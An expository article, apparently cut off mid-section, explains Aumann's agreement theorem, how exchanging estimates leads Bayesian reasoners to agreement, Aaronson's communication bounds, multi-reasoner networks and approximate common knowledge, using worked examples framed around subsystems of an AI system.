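# Aumann's agreement theorem and whether bounded AI reasoners with shared priors must agree

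## What Aumann's theorem says and what it assumes

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two reasoners who start with the same beliefs and then receive different evidence. Under strict conditions, they cannot openly hold different opinions about the same event. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

The theorem is relevant to AI systems that consist of several parts. Suppose that two parts of one system start from the same prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything before seeing any evidence. One part reads a company's server logs and the other reads its customer complaints, and they arrive at different probabilities that last night's software update caused a fault. They can still disagree after each learns the other's probability. But Aumann's theorem shows that the two probabilities must be equal if they are common knowledge,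 even though the parts have seen different data. Common knowledge means that both parts know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

### States, priors and partitions

The theorem's model starts with the set Ω of all possible states of the world. Each state is a complete description of the facts relevant to the question, including what each reasoner has observed. The true state is ω. An event is any set of states, such as all those in which the update caused the fault, and it occurs if it contains ω.

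A prior μ assigns a probability to each state. The theorem requires both reasoners to have the same prior, called a common prior. In the simplest version, Ω is finite and every state has positive probability.

Each observation a reasoner could make leaves a set of states that it cannot tell apart. These sets, called cells, do not overlap and together make up Ω. This division of Ω is the reasoner's information partition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example with four states in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), a talk for high-school students. A person is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with a prior probability of 1/4. Reasoner A learns the person's sex and reasoner B learns whether the person is young or old. If the person is an old woman, A's cell is {old woman, young woman} and B's cell is {old woman, old man}.

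A reasoner's posterior for an event is its probability after taking its evidence into account. A Bayesian reasoner finds it by conditioning: it drops every state outside its cell and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. For an event E and a cell H,

μ(E | H) = μ(E ∩ H) / μ(H),

where E ∩ H contains the states that lie in both. In the example, A's posterior for "the person is a woman" is 1 and B's is 1/2. Neither has made a mistake. Different cells ordinarily lead to different posteriors.

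A reasoner knows an event if the reasoner's whole cell lies inside the event, so that the event occurs in every state the reasoner still considers possible. Here A knows that the person is a woman and B does not, but B knows that A knows the person's sex, because that is true in all four states. B knows what A's cells are but not which one A is in. The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* lists common knowledge of the partitions as a condition of the theorem. Aumann's one-sentence statement leaves this condition implicit.

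### Common knowledge and the meet

Aaronson uses an old puzzle to show why the infinite layers in the definition of common knowledge matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not its own, so each knows that at least one of them is muddy. Neither knows that the other knows this, because each thinks its own forehead may be clean. A teacher asks them to stand up if they know that their own forehead is muddy, and however often the teacher asks, nobody stands. Then the teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy and asks again. Nobody stands the first time. The second time both do, since each can reason that if its own forehead were clean, the other child would have stood up the first time. Both children already knew what the teacher announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge, which let them work out that their own foreheads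 were muddy.

Because nobody can check infinitely many layers one at a time, Aumann replaced them with a single test, which uses the meet of the two partitions. Merging some of a partition's cells produces a coarser partition. The meet is the finest common coarsening, meaning the finest partition that can be formed both by merging A's cells and by merging B's. M(ω) denotes the cell of the meet that contains the true state. We can find it by starting with A's cell at ω, adding every cell of B's that overlaps it, then adding every cell of A's that overlaps the enlarged set, and "zigzagging", as Aaronson puts it, until the set stops growing.

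An event F is common knowledge at ω exactly when M(ω) lies inside F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* contains a proof that this test is equivalent to the layered definition. One direction, that F is common knowledge if M(ω) lies inside it, has a short proof. Each reasoner's cells lie either entirely inside M(ω) or entirely outside it. So at every state in M(ω), both reasoners know that the true state is in M(ω), both know that both know it, and so on. If M(ω) lies inside F, the same holds for F.

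For the other direction, suppose that M(ω) contains some state outside F. The zigzag from ω to this state is a chain of overlapping cells. The reasoner whose cell is last in the chain does not know F anywhere in that cell. In the cell before it, the other reasoner does not know that this reasoner knows F. Continuing back to ω gives some sentence of the form "A knows that B knows that A knows F" that is false in the true state, so F is not common knowledge.

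In Aaronson's example, the zigzag from "old woman" reaches "young woman" and "old man", and then "young man". M(ω) is therefore all of Ω, and A and B have no common knowledge beyond what they had from the prior. Had B learned both the age and the sex, the meet would have two cells, the men and the women, and the person's sex would be common knowledge.

### The theorem and its proof

Let the set of states Ω be finite, and let A and B share a prior μ that gives every state a positive probability. Let p and q be A's and B's posteriors for an event E at the true state ω. The theorem is that if it is common knowledge at ω that A's posterior is p and B's is q, then p = q.

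Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, prove this in a few lines. Write M for M(ω). Since the meet is a coarsening of A's partition, M consists of whole cells of A's: H₁, H₂ and so on up to Hₙ. Common knowledge of A's posterior means that the posterior is p at every state in M, and therefore on each of these cells. By the formula for conditioning,

μ(E ∩ Hₖ) = p · μ(Hₖ) for every k from 1 to n.

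Now add up the n equations. The cells do not overlap and together they fill M, so the left-hand sides add up to μ(E ∩ M) and the right-hand sides to p · μ(M). Dividing by μ(M) gives

p = μ(E ∩ M) / μ(M) = μ(E | M).

B's partition cuts the same set M into different cells, but the same addition gives q = μ(E | M). Hence p = q.

M is like a school, and the two partitions are like two ways of dividing its pupils into classes. If the pass rate is 40% in every class, it is 40% in the whole school. If the same pupils are sorted into different classes, and those classes all share one pass rate, that rate must also be 40%.

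Aaronson gives the argument for the expected value of any numerical quantity, which includes the probability of an event as a special case. So A and B also cannot have common knowledge that they expect different repair costs, or different payoffs from the same plan. He mentions a related result that reasoners with a common prior and common knowledge of each other's rationality should never trade a stock purely to speculate. If A offers to sell at $50, the offer is evidence that A has information that puts the value below $50, and once B takes this into account, B no longer wants to buy.

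The four-state example also satisfies the theorem's premise if E is the event that the person is either an old man or a young woman. A's posterior is 1/2 whether A learns "man" or "woman", and B's posterior is 1/2 whether B learns "old" or "young". Both posteriors are constant across all four states, so they are common knowledge, and they are equal, as the theorem requires.

### Nine states in which two reasoners disagree

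The premise fails more often than it holds, and a slightly larger example shows how. Take nine states, numbered 1 to 9, each with prior probability 1/9. A's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. B's cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event E is {3,4}. The true state is 1, so E has not occurred.

A cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. One of them belongs to E, so A's posterior is 1/3. B cannot tell states 1 to 4 apart, and two of them belong to E, so B's posterior is 1/2. The table gives both posteriors for each possible true state.

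| True state | A's cell | A's posterior for E | B's cell | B's posterior for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

At state 1, the two reasoners know each other's posteriors without communicating. A considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, and B's posterior is 1/2 in all of them. B considers states 1 to 4 possible, and A's posterior is 1/3 in all of them. Both therefore know that they disagree and by how much, and A also knows that B knows this. They are knowingly disagreeing in the everyday sense, although they have a common prior and neither has made an error.

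A knows B's posterior, but B does not know that A knows it, so the posterior is not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 4, where A's cell would be {4,5,6}. A could not then tell whether B's posterior was 1/2, as in state 4, or 0, as in states 5 and 6.

Computing the meet leads to the same conclusion. Starting from state 1, A's cell adds states 2 and 3, and B's cell adds 4. A's cell {4,5,6} then adds 5 and 6, B's cell {5,6,7,8} adds 7 and 8, and A's cell {7,8,9} adds 9, so M(1) is all of Ω. A's posterior is not 1/3 throughout Ω and B's is not 1/2 throughout Ω, so neither posterior is common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

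Part of the proof still holds. Over the nine states, A's posterior averages 3/9 × 1/3 + 3/9 × 1/3 + 3/9 × 0 = 2/9, and B's averages 4/9 × 1/2 + 4/9 × 0 + 1/9 × 0 = 2/9. Both equal the prior probability of E. Reasoners with a common prior always have equal average posteriors, whatever their evidence. Common knowledge of the posteriors also implies that each reasoner's posterior is the same in every state of M. Equal averages guarantee equal posteriors in the true state only when this condition holds.

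With these two partitions, no common prior that gives every state a positive probability could make it common knowledge that A and B agree about E. In state 5, which belongs to M(1) whatever the prior, B is certain that E has not occurred, while A cannot exclude state 4 and so gives E a probability above zero. Lehrer and Samet's *Agreeing to agree* gives the general condition under which agreement can be common knowledge. There must be some nonempty, finite event at which it is common knowledge that the reasoners cannot tell whether E occurred, and this must still hold once that event itself becomes common knowledge. The nine-state example fails this condition because B can sometimes tell whether E occurred.

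### Stronger claims that do not follow

Popular accounts often leave out some of the theorem's assumptions. In *Can Rational People Truly Disagree?*, the investment managers White and Haghani (2025) introduce an interview with Aumann by writing that "rational, truth-seeking people simply cannot 'agree to disagree'". Their sentence mentions neither the common prior nor common knowledge. On the same page, the physicist Sean Carroll, speaking "roughly", includes shared priors and describes the two reasoners as reaching agreement by updating on each other's opinions.

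Carroll's version describes a process, but the theorem concerns a single moment at which the posteriors are already common knowledge. It does not establish whether two reasoners who meet will ever reach such a moment. A and B have not reached it at state 1. They would if they announced their posteriors in turn, because the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in a separate 1982 result that this process always leads to common knowledge of the posteriors when the set of states is finite.

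Reasoners can satisfy the theorem without sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the two numbers match. Each gives this a probability of 1/6 before rolling and still 1/6 after, whatever the roll. Their probabilities are equal and common knowledge, so hearing them again would teach neither player anything. But if both dice show a six and Alice tells Bob her number, his probability rises from 1/6 to 1.

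The review adds that such cases are rare. If the dice are very slightly loaded, with chances between 16.4% and 17.0% for the six faces, Alice's posterior depends on her roll, and announcing the posterior reveals the roll. Still, equal posteriors alone don't indicate that the reasoners have shared the evidence behind them.

The dice example also shows that the agreed probability can be misleading. If both dice land on six, both players think a match is unlikely. Each has used its evidence perfectly and they agree, as in the theorem, but someone who saw both dice would know that they match. More generally, A and B agree on μ(E | M), the prior's average over a set of states, so if the prior is badly wrong about the world, they will agree on a badly wrong number.

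### The conditions

An open and lasting disagreement shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, but not which one. The economist Stephen Morris argued that since people publicly disagree all the time, the common prior is the natural condition to doubt. The philosopher Harvey Lederman answers in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof depends on further assumptions that Aumann's one-sentence version omits, including that the reasoners have common knowledge of which prior they share.

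The proof uses the common prior in its last step, where p and q equal the same average because both reasoners compute it with the same μ. Without a common prior, the theorem fails. For example, two reasoners with no evidence, whose priors for an event are 0.3 and 0.6, can announce these numbers publicly, and their disagreement is then common knowledge. Lederman reports that Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that differences in probability should reflect only differences in information. Many Bayesians do not accept this and regard a prior as each person's own starting point.

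The proof relies on Bayesian updating when it sets each posterior equal to μ(E | H). A bounded reasoner, one with too little time or memory to compute its exact posterior, may hold a different value. Suppose that B, in the four-state example, cannot compute the probability of "old man or young woman" and always settles on 0.6. If this habit is common knowledge, the posteriors 0.5 and 0.6 are also common knowledge, and they remain different.

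Common knowledge of the posteriors makes each one constant across M. The nine-state example shows that two or three layers of "A knows that B knows" cannot replace the whole series. Separate theorems address how far apart the posteriors can be when common knowledge holds only approximately.

The formal theorem does not assume honest reporting, because in the model each reasoner's partition already determines what it knows about the other's posterior. In practice, a reasoner usually learns the other's posterior from an announcement, which makes the posterior common knowledge only if the speaker is honest and its honesty is common knowledge. This is why Aaronson's informal statement of the theorem gives Alice and Bob common knowledge of each other's honesty as well as their rationality.

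## How exchanging estimates produces agreement, and how many messages it takes

Two reasoners can make their posteriors common knowledge by announcing them in turn. In the standard protocol, A announces its posterior for an event, B updates on that number and announces its new posterior, A updates on B's number and announces again, and so on. The reasoners share only their estimates, not the evidence behind them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if the prior is common and both information partitions are finite, the announcements become equal after finitely many steps.

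### Why the exchange ends

The proof tracks the set K of states consistent with everything the reasoners have announced so far. At the start, K is all of Ω. When A announces 1/3, both reasoners can remove from K every state in which A would have announced a different number. An announcement is informative if it removes at least one state.

A's announcement depends only on A's cell and on the earlier announcements, which both reasoners have heard. An informative announcement by A therefore rules out every state that was still possible in at least one of A's cells. The cell containing the true state is never ruled out, so if A's partition has n₁ cells, A can make at most n₁ − 1 informative announcements. Likewise, B, with n₂ cells, can make at most n₂ − 1. If both reasoners announce at every step, agreement takes fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, the limit given in *Information and Learning in Economic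 Theory* (2022).

Eventually A and B make consecutive uninformative announcements. A's posterior is then constant across the states of K, and so is B's. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

### The nine-state dialogue

In the nine-state example, the true state is 1 and E = {3,4}. A's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and B's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. A and B exchange estimates as follows.

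| Message | Announcement | States left in K | What the speaker would have announced in the states removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 |
| 2 | B: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 0 in states 5 and 6 |
| 3 | A: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 1 in state 4 |
| 4 | B: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | no states removed |

Neither reasoner learns anything new about the true state from messages 1 and 2, because each already knew what the other would announce. The messages change what each knows about the other's knowledge, as the teacher's announcement does for the muddy children. If the true state had been 4, A's cell would have been {4,5,6}, and B's announcement of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6. A would then have known that the state was 4, which belongs to E, and announced 1. When A instead announces 1/3 again in message 3, B can rule out state 4, and its posterior falls from 1/2 to 1/3, the same as A's.

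If the true state had been 4, the announcements would have been 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1. If both reasoners announce simultaneously, as in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, B announces 1/2 twice before changing its estimate.

Only B's estimate changes in this dialogue, though neither reasoner is more stubborn than the other. An announcement is evidence about what the speaker has observed, so the final estimate need not lie between the starting ones. In an example from the LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people start with the same estimate and both raise it. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each gives a probability of 90% that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces 90%, Benjamin learns that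 she also saw heads. If she saw the same flip as he did, this adds nothing, but if she saw the other one, his probability should rise to about 99%. Weighing the two possibilities, he arrives at 94%, and so does she once he announces it.

All of this depends on each reasoner knowing the other's partition, because each must know what the other would have announced in other states. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, argues that this knowledge follows from the definition of a state, since a complete description of the world includes what each reasoner knows. He concedes that if each reasoner's memory holds n bits, a reasoner seems to need more than n bits to reason about all the possible contents of both memories. He leaves this unresolved, remarking that only a small part of a memory is likely to be relevant to any one topic.

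### How strange a rational dialogue can look

The nine-state dialogue settles quickly, but not all dialogues do. For any whole number n, *We Can't Disagree Forever* contains an example in which the two reasoners repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of alternating estimates could be the start of a dialogue between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The only restriction is that once one reasoner announces 0 or 1, the other must announce the same number from then on.

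In one of their examples, rescaled here to 80 equally likely states, two reasoners agree on 1/4 and then jump to 3/4. A knows which row of the table contains the true state, and B knows which column. Each entry gives the number of states in which E occurs and the number in which it does not.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 9 with E, 3 without | none | 24 without |
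| **Row 2** | none | 3 with E | 9 without |
| **Row 3** | 24 without | 8 with E | none |

The true state is in row 1 and column 1. A announces 9/36 = 1/4, as it would have in any row, so B learns nothing. B also announces 9/36 = 1/4. B would have announced 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3, so A now knows that the state is in column 1. Only 12 states remain in A's row, 9 of them in E, so A announces 3/4. A would have announced 0 in row 3, so B also moves to 3/4.

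The general construction builds the dialogue backwards from the last announcement. To put an announcement b before a dialogue we have already built, we add states to each of the first speaker's cells, some in which E occurs and some in which it does not, in the proportion that makes the speaker's posterior b in every cell. The listener therefore learns nothing from the first announcement. The listener recognises the added states and knows whether E occurred in them, so it would announce 1 or 0 in those states. Any other announcement rules them out, and the existing dialogue follows.

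So nobody can tell from a finite transcript of estimates alone that the speakers are irrational, unless one of them ignores a claim of certainty. But the odd dialogues arise only in special circumstances. In another of their examples, A keeps estimating 3/4 while B twice answers 1/4 before giving way. The prior probability of that whole dialogue is about 1.1%.

### A bound that does not depend on the amount of data

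A guarantee of agreement after finitely many messages is weak, since the number of states can be finite and still extremely large. Aaronson initially conjectured that honest, rational people might fail to agree because the conversation would take absurdly long, but he later proved roughly the opposite.

In his setting A holds a string of n bits, B holds another, and both want to estimate a quantity f that lies between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. He relaxes the goal from exact to approximate agreement. A and B (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by at most ε, except with probability at most δ:

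Pr[ |A's estimate − B's estimate| > ε ] ≤ δ.

The probability is over states drawn from the common prior. Aaronson regards this kind of probable, approximate agreement as more fundamental than exact agreement. He writes that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about whether the sea will rise 30 centimetres by 2100 and bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4.

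His central theorem is that under the standard protocol A and B (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, a bound that does not depend on n.

The proof tracks the mean square of the latest estimate, averaged over all states. Let a be the estimate that A has just announced and b the estimate that B holds after hearing it. Both vary from state to state. Consider the states in which A would announce one particular value, say 0.3. The average of f over these states is 0.3. B has heard the announcement, so B's cells divide up exactly this set of states, and B's estimates over the set must also average 0.3. The same holds for every value that A might announce, so the mean of the product ab equals the mean of a². Expanding the square gives

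mean of (b − a)² = mean of b² − 2 × mean of ab + mean of a² = mean of b² − mean of a².

Suppose that A and B do not yet (ε, δ)-agree. Then a and b differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, so the mean of (b − a)² is greater than δε². Each message sent while they disagree therefore raises the mean square of the estimates by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean square does too, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

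In the nine-state dialogue, the mean squares of the four announced estimates are 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27. The mean square stops rising at the fourth announcement, when B's estimate equals A's in every state.

For ε = δ = 0.1, δε² is 0.001, so 1,000 messages suffice, however much data each reasoner holds. For Aaronson's example of 1/4 and 3/4, the limit is 64. Tightening the same proof lowers both limits. Let m be the prior mean of f. The mean square starts at m² or above, since the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean. It cannot exceed m, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. It therefore rises by at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4, so 250 messages are enough for ε = δ = 0.1.

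This also limits how likely long disagreements can be. Suppose that, with prior probability P, two reasoners' successive announcements stay 1/2 apart for 1,000 messages. Those messages alone raise the mean square by P × 1,000 × 1/4. Since the total rise is at most 1/4, P is at most 1 in 1,000. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's examples can last any number of messages, but the longer one lasts, the lower the prior probability the reasoners must give it.

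Aaronson compares reaching agreement with computing a function of two people's data. For a randomly chosen f, A and B would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to learn its value to within 1/10 with high probability. Agreement takes far fewer bits because the estimates have to match each other but not f. With a random f, each reasoner's own data gives almost no information about the value, so both estimates start near the overall average and the reasoners agree before exchanging any messages.

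Aaronson explains the bound by picturing the estimates as an unbiased random walk between 0 and 1. A walk with steps of size ε usually needs about 1/ε² steps to reach one end. He concludes that if Bob gives a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050 and Alice replies that it is 90%, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not 10% or 15%. This claim is a little too strong. In the nine-state example, A's estimate is 1/3, and A knows that B will answer 1/2. But an observer who hears only the announcements cannot predict the direction of the next disagreement. After A's first message, such an observer considers states 1 to 6 possible and expects B to announce 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3, the same as A's estimate. The proof of the 1/(δε²) bound needs only this weaker fact.

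### Messages of two bits

An exact estimate is a real number, whose digits can encode a great deal of information. As with the slightly loaded dice, announcing an exact posterior almost always reveals what the speaker has observed, so a single announcement usually has the same result as pooling the data. A bound on the number of messages therefore means little if each message can be as long as the data.

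Aaronson therefore gives a version in which each message is two bits long. It relies on an imagined observer, Charlie, who has the same prior as A and B and hears every message but has no data of his own. A and B know everything Charlie knows, so both can work out his current estimate. The speaker sends "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

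In the nine-state example with ε = 0.1, Charlie begins at the prior probability of E, which is 2/9. A's estimate of 1/3 is more than ε above this, so A sends "high" and Charlie moves to 1/3. B's estimate of 1/2 is more than ε above that, so B sends "high" and Charlie moves to 1/2. A's estimate is still 1/3, so A sends "low". A would have sent "high" in state 4, so B and Charlie both rule out state 4 and move to 1/3. B's estimate now matches Charlie's, so B sends "medium". The dialogue ends at the same estimate as before, after eight bits.

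In general, if A and B differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from Charlie by more than ε/2. Suppose A does, and A's estimate is higher than Charlie's. After A sends "high", Charlie's new estimate is an average over states in which A's estimate exceeds Charlie's old one by more than ε/4. Charlie's estimate therefore rises by more than ε/4, which raises the mean square of his estimates. If B is the one far from Charlie, then either B's next message moves Charlie in the same way, or the gap has already closed because B or Charlie has just moved a long way, which also raises a mean square. The mean squares for A, B and Charlie cannot exceed 1 each, so the limit is again of order 1/(δε²) messages.

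Aaronson's proof allows up to 3,072/(δε²) messages, and he did not try to reduce the constant. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 3 million messages, or 768 kilobytes. Two reasoners whose combined data is smaller than this would do better to exchange the data and agree exactly. The guarantee becomes useful when they hold far more data than they can send.

### How good the bound is, and what it leaves out

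Aaronson could prove only a much weaker lower bound on the communication needed. Suppose A and B each hold a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, and f is proportional to their sum. To bring their estimates within ε, each must convey its number to roughly that precision, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.1 this is three or four bits, while the upper bound is hundreds of messages. Aaronson left open whether any case requires a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε, whatever the protocol.

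He did show that the standard protocol itself can be nearly as slow as his bound. A holds a string of values x₁, x₂ and so on, each +1 or −1, and B holds a similar string y₁, y₂ and so on. Apart from a correction that keeps it between 0 and 1, the quantity to estimate is

f = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …).

At first A knows x₁ and B does not, so their estimates differ by 2ε. A's announcement reveals x₁, which removes that difference, but B can now evaluate x₁y₁ and A cannot, so the estimates differ by 2ε again. B's reply reveals y₁, which removes the second difference but lets A evaluate y₁x₂, creating a third of the same size. This continues to the end of the strings.

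The strings can't be too long, or the sum would leave the range from 0 to 1. Their length grows as 1/ε² divided by a logarithmic factor, so the growth rate in Aaronson's bound is nearly right for the standard protocol. But with δ = 1/2, his formula gives about 26 messages for ε = 0.01, where the bound allows 20,000, and about 1,900 messages for ε = 0.001, where the bound allows 2 million.

For the same f, Aaronson claims that an "attenuated" protocol needs only two messages, one each way, whose length depends on δ but not on ε. Each reasoner sends its first few values, but replaces more and more of them with coin flips along the string. The idea is that the disagreement comes from stopping abruptly, and that phasing the values out gradually would split it into many small pieces that mostly cancel.

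But his proof has a gap. It calculates each final estimate from the other reasoner's true values, scaled down, whereas each reasoner has only the noisy values it received. Halfway along the string, a value has a one in four chance of arriving wrong. If only one of the two values in a product such as x₅y₅ arrives wrong, the two estimates of that product differ enough to separate the totals by 2ε. The two-message claim therefore needs a better proof, but the standard protocol is slow regardless.

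Exact agreement takes far more communication. In the worst case it takes 2n bits, which means both reasoners send their entire strings. Agreeing is then harder than computing f, which never takes more than n bits because one reasoner can send its string and the other can do the calculation.

The theorem guarantees only that, under the shared prior, A and B will end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, so they may remain far apart in some states after the agreed number of messages. Aaronson conjectures that for some choices of f and prior, coming within ε in every state would take a number of bits proportional to n. If the shared prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that both reasoners considered very unlikely, and then the theorem gives almost no assurance that they will agree.

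The theorem also doesn't specify in advance at which message they will (ε, δ)-agree, and they can agree after one message and disagree after the next, as in the 80-state example when A's estimate jumps from 1/4 to 3/4. The mean-square argument still limits the total number of messages that leave a disagreement of this size, because each one, whenever it comes, uses up part of the same fixed amount by which the mean square can rise.

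Later work has built on the protocol without replacing these bounds. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, follows Aaronson's paper directly but measures disagreement by the squared distance between estimates, which simplifies the statement. To bring the mean squared difference down to ε, 1/ε messages are enough, because each message that leaves it above ε raises the mean square by more than ε. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a version in which the two parties announce the action they expect to be best instead of an estimate. The number of bits exchanged can then be arbitrarily large, even in problems that a short conversation of another kind would solve. Aaronson's guarantee of approximate agreement on a number therefore does not automatically carry over to agreement on a choice.

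### More than two reasoners

With three or more reasoners, whether they reach agreement can depend on who hears each announcement. If everybody hears every announcement, the two-reasoner result extends easily. Koessler (2000) reports in a survey that Cave proved this in 1983 for any announcement rule that is union consistent. A rule is union consistent if a reasoner who would send the same message on learning X as on learning Y, where X and Y exclude each other, would also send that message on learning only that one of the two is true. Announcing posteriors satisfies this condition, and so does announcing a best action, since an action that is best given X and best given Y is also best given "X or Y".

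Parikh and Krasucki (1990) studied reasoners who send private messages along the links of a network. They showed that union consistency is then not enough to guarantee agreement. The network must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of links leads from every reasoner to every other, and the messages must satisfy a convexity condition. Roughly, the message sent on learning "X or Y" must be a weighted average of the messages for X and for Y. Posteriors satisfy this condition, but recommended actions do not. Koessler adds that Krasucki proved in 1996 that union consistency is enough if the network has no cycles, as when everyone communicates through a central hub. Reasoners who pass probabilities around a loop will end in agreement, but these theorems do not guarantee agreement if they pass on only verdicts such as "restart the server".

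Aaronson turned Parikh and Krasucki's result into a bound. Let N be the number of reasoners and d the diameter of the network, which is the largest number of links that a message must cross to get from one reasoner to another by the shortest route. In his spanning-tree protocol one reasoner serves as the root. Estimates travel outwards from the root until they have reached everyone, then travel back to the root, and the cycle repeats. Every pair of reasoners (ε, δ)-agrees after a number of messages of order

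Nd²/(δε²).

The factor N appears because each full cycle takes about 2N messages. Two reasoners far apart in the network are joined through the root by a path of at most 2d links, so if they disagree, some pair of neighbours on the path must disagree by at least 1/(2d) as much. Progress depends on the square of this smaller disagreement, which gives the factor d².

Suppose an AI system consists of 1,000 subsystems, each with its own data and computing budget, and that they share a prior and take ε = δ = 0.1. If all of them exchange messages with a central hub, d is 2 and the formula gives 4 million messages, or 4,000 per subsystem, up to a constant factor. If they form a ring in which each can send only to the next, d is 999 and the formula gives about a trillion messages. The formula depends on the network's layout but not on how much data each subsystem holds. Aaronson expects that the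 bound would fall if many reasoners sent messages at the same time, and he notes that a random order of messages would also work.

The guarantee covers each pair separately. A thousand subsystems form 499,500 pairs, so with δ = 0.1, nearly 50,000 pairs on average could still differ by more than 0.1. To make all pairs agree at once with probability 0.9, Aaronson would replace δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by a million. Using a hub gives a smaller increase. If every subsystem is within ε/2 of the hub, all of them are within ε of one another, and it is enough for each to meet this condition with probability at least 1 − δ/N. The bound then rises by a factor of 4,000, to 16 billion messages.

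These figures are for a single question. A system that has to agree on thousands of quantities may need a separate conversation for each, while pooling the data once would settle all of them. The figures also leave out the computation needed for each message. Before sending one, a subsystem must calculate an exact posterior from its data and the whole conversation so far. However, Aaronson also gives a noisy version of the protocol that bounded reasoners can simulate.

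## When common knowledge is only approximate

The standard protocol assumes that both reasoners hear every announcement and that this is common knowledge. Computer networks do not guarantee these conditions, because messages can arrive late or not at all, and a sender often cannot tell which ones arrived. The reasoners then cannot reach strict common knowledge, but they can come close to it, and if they do, their posteriors are also close to each other.

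### The coordinated attack problem

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analysed a problem the computer scientist Jim Gray had posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will attack with him.

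General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A needs a confirmation. B sends one, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it, so B needs A to confirm the confirmation. Even if every message gets through, each confirmation needs another, so neither general can attack.

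Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no other scheme works. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know about the plan. Suppose k delivered messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if it did not arrive. So k messages were enough, which contradicts the assumption.

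A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and so every layer of "A knows that B knows", but each delivered message adds at most one layer. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general result that if communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication.

Delays can also prevent common knowledge. According to a theorem in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, if messages can take arbitrarily long, it never becomes common knowledge that a message has arrived. Even a millisecond of uncertainty can prevent it. Suppose a message arrives either at once or one millisecond later, and A and B have no shared clock. One millisecond after sending it, A knows B has it. B can't tell whether the message was delayed, so B must wait a millisecond after receiving it to be sure A knows B has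 it. A must then wait two milliseconds after sending it to be sure B has finished waiting. Each further layer of knowledge takes more time, so A and B never reach common knowledge.

Subsystems on a network are in the same position as the generals. Halpern and Moses point out that processors whose knowledge comes entirely from one shared memory avoid this problem, because whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. Processors can also have common knowledge of information that a designer puts into each of them before it joins the system. Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that processors can often attain by exchanging messages, such as those needed to act within a fixed time of each other. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a new definition of common knowledge that allows it to arise despite any amount of timing uncertainty.

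### The electronic mail game

Unlike the generals in the coordinated attack problem, who insist on certainty, the players in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) only want to maximise their expected payoff, but they still fail to coordinate.

In one numerical version, two players each choose to stay or switch. Conditions are normal with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. Each player gains 1 if both stay in normal conditions or both switch in bad ones. A player who switches alone loses 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are bad, player 1's computer e-mails player 2's, and each computer then automatically confirms every e-mail it receives. Each e-mail has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many e-mails their own computer has sent, then chooses.

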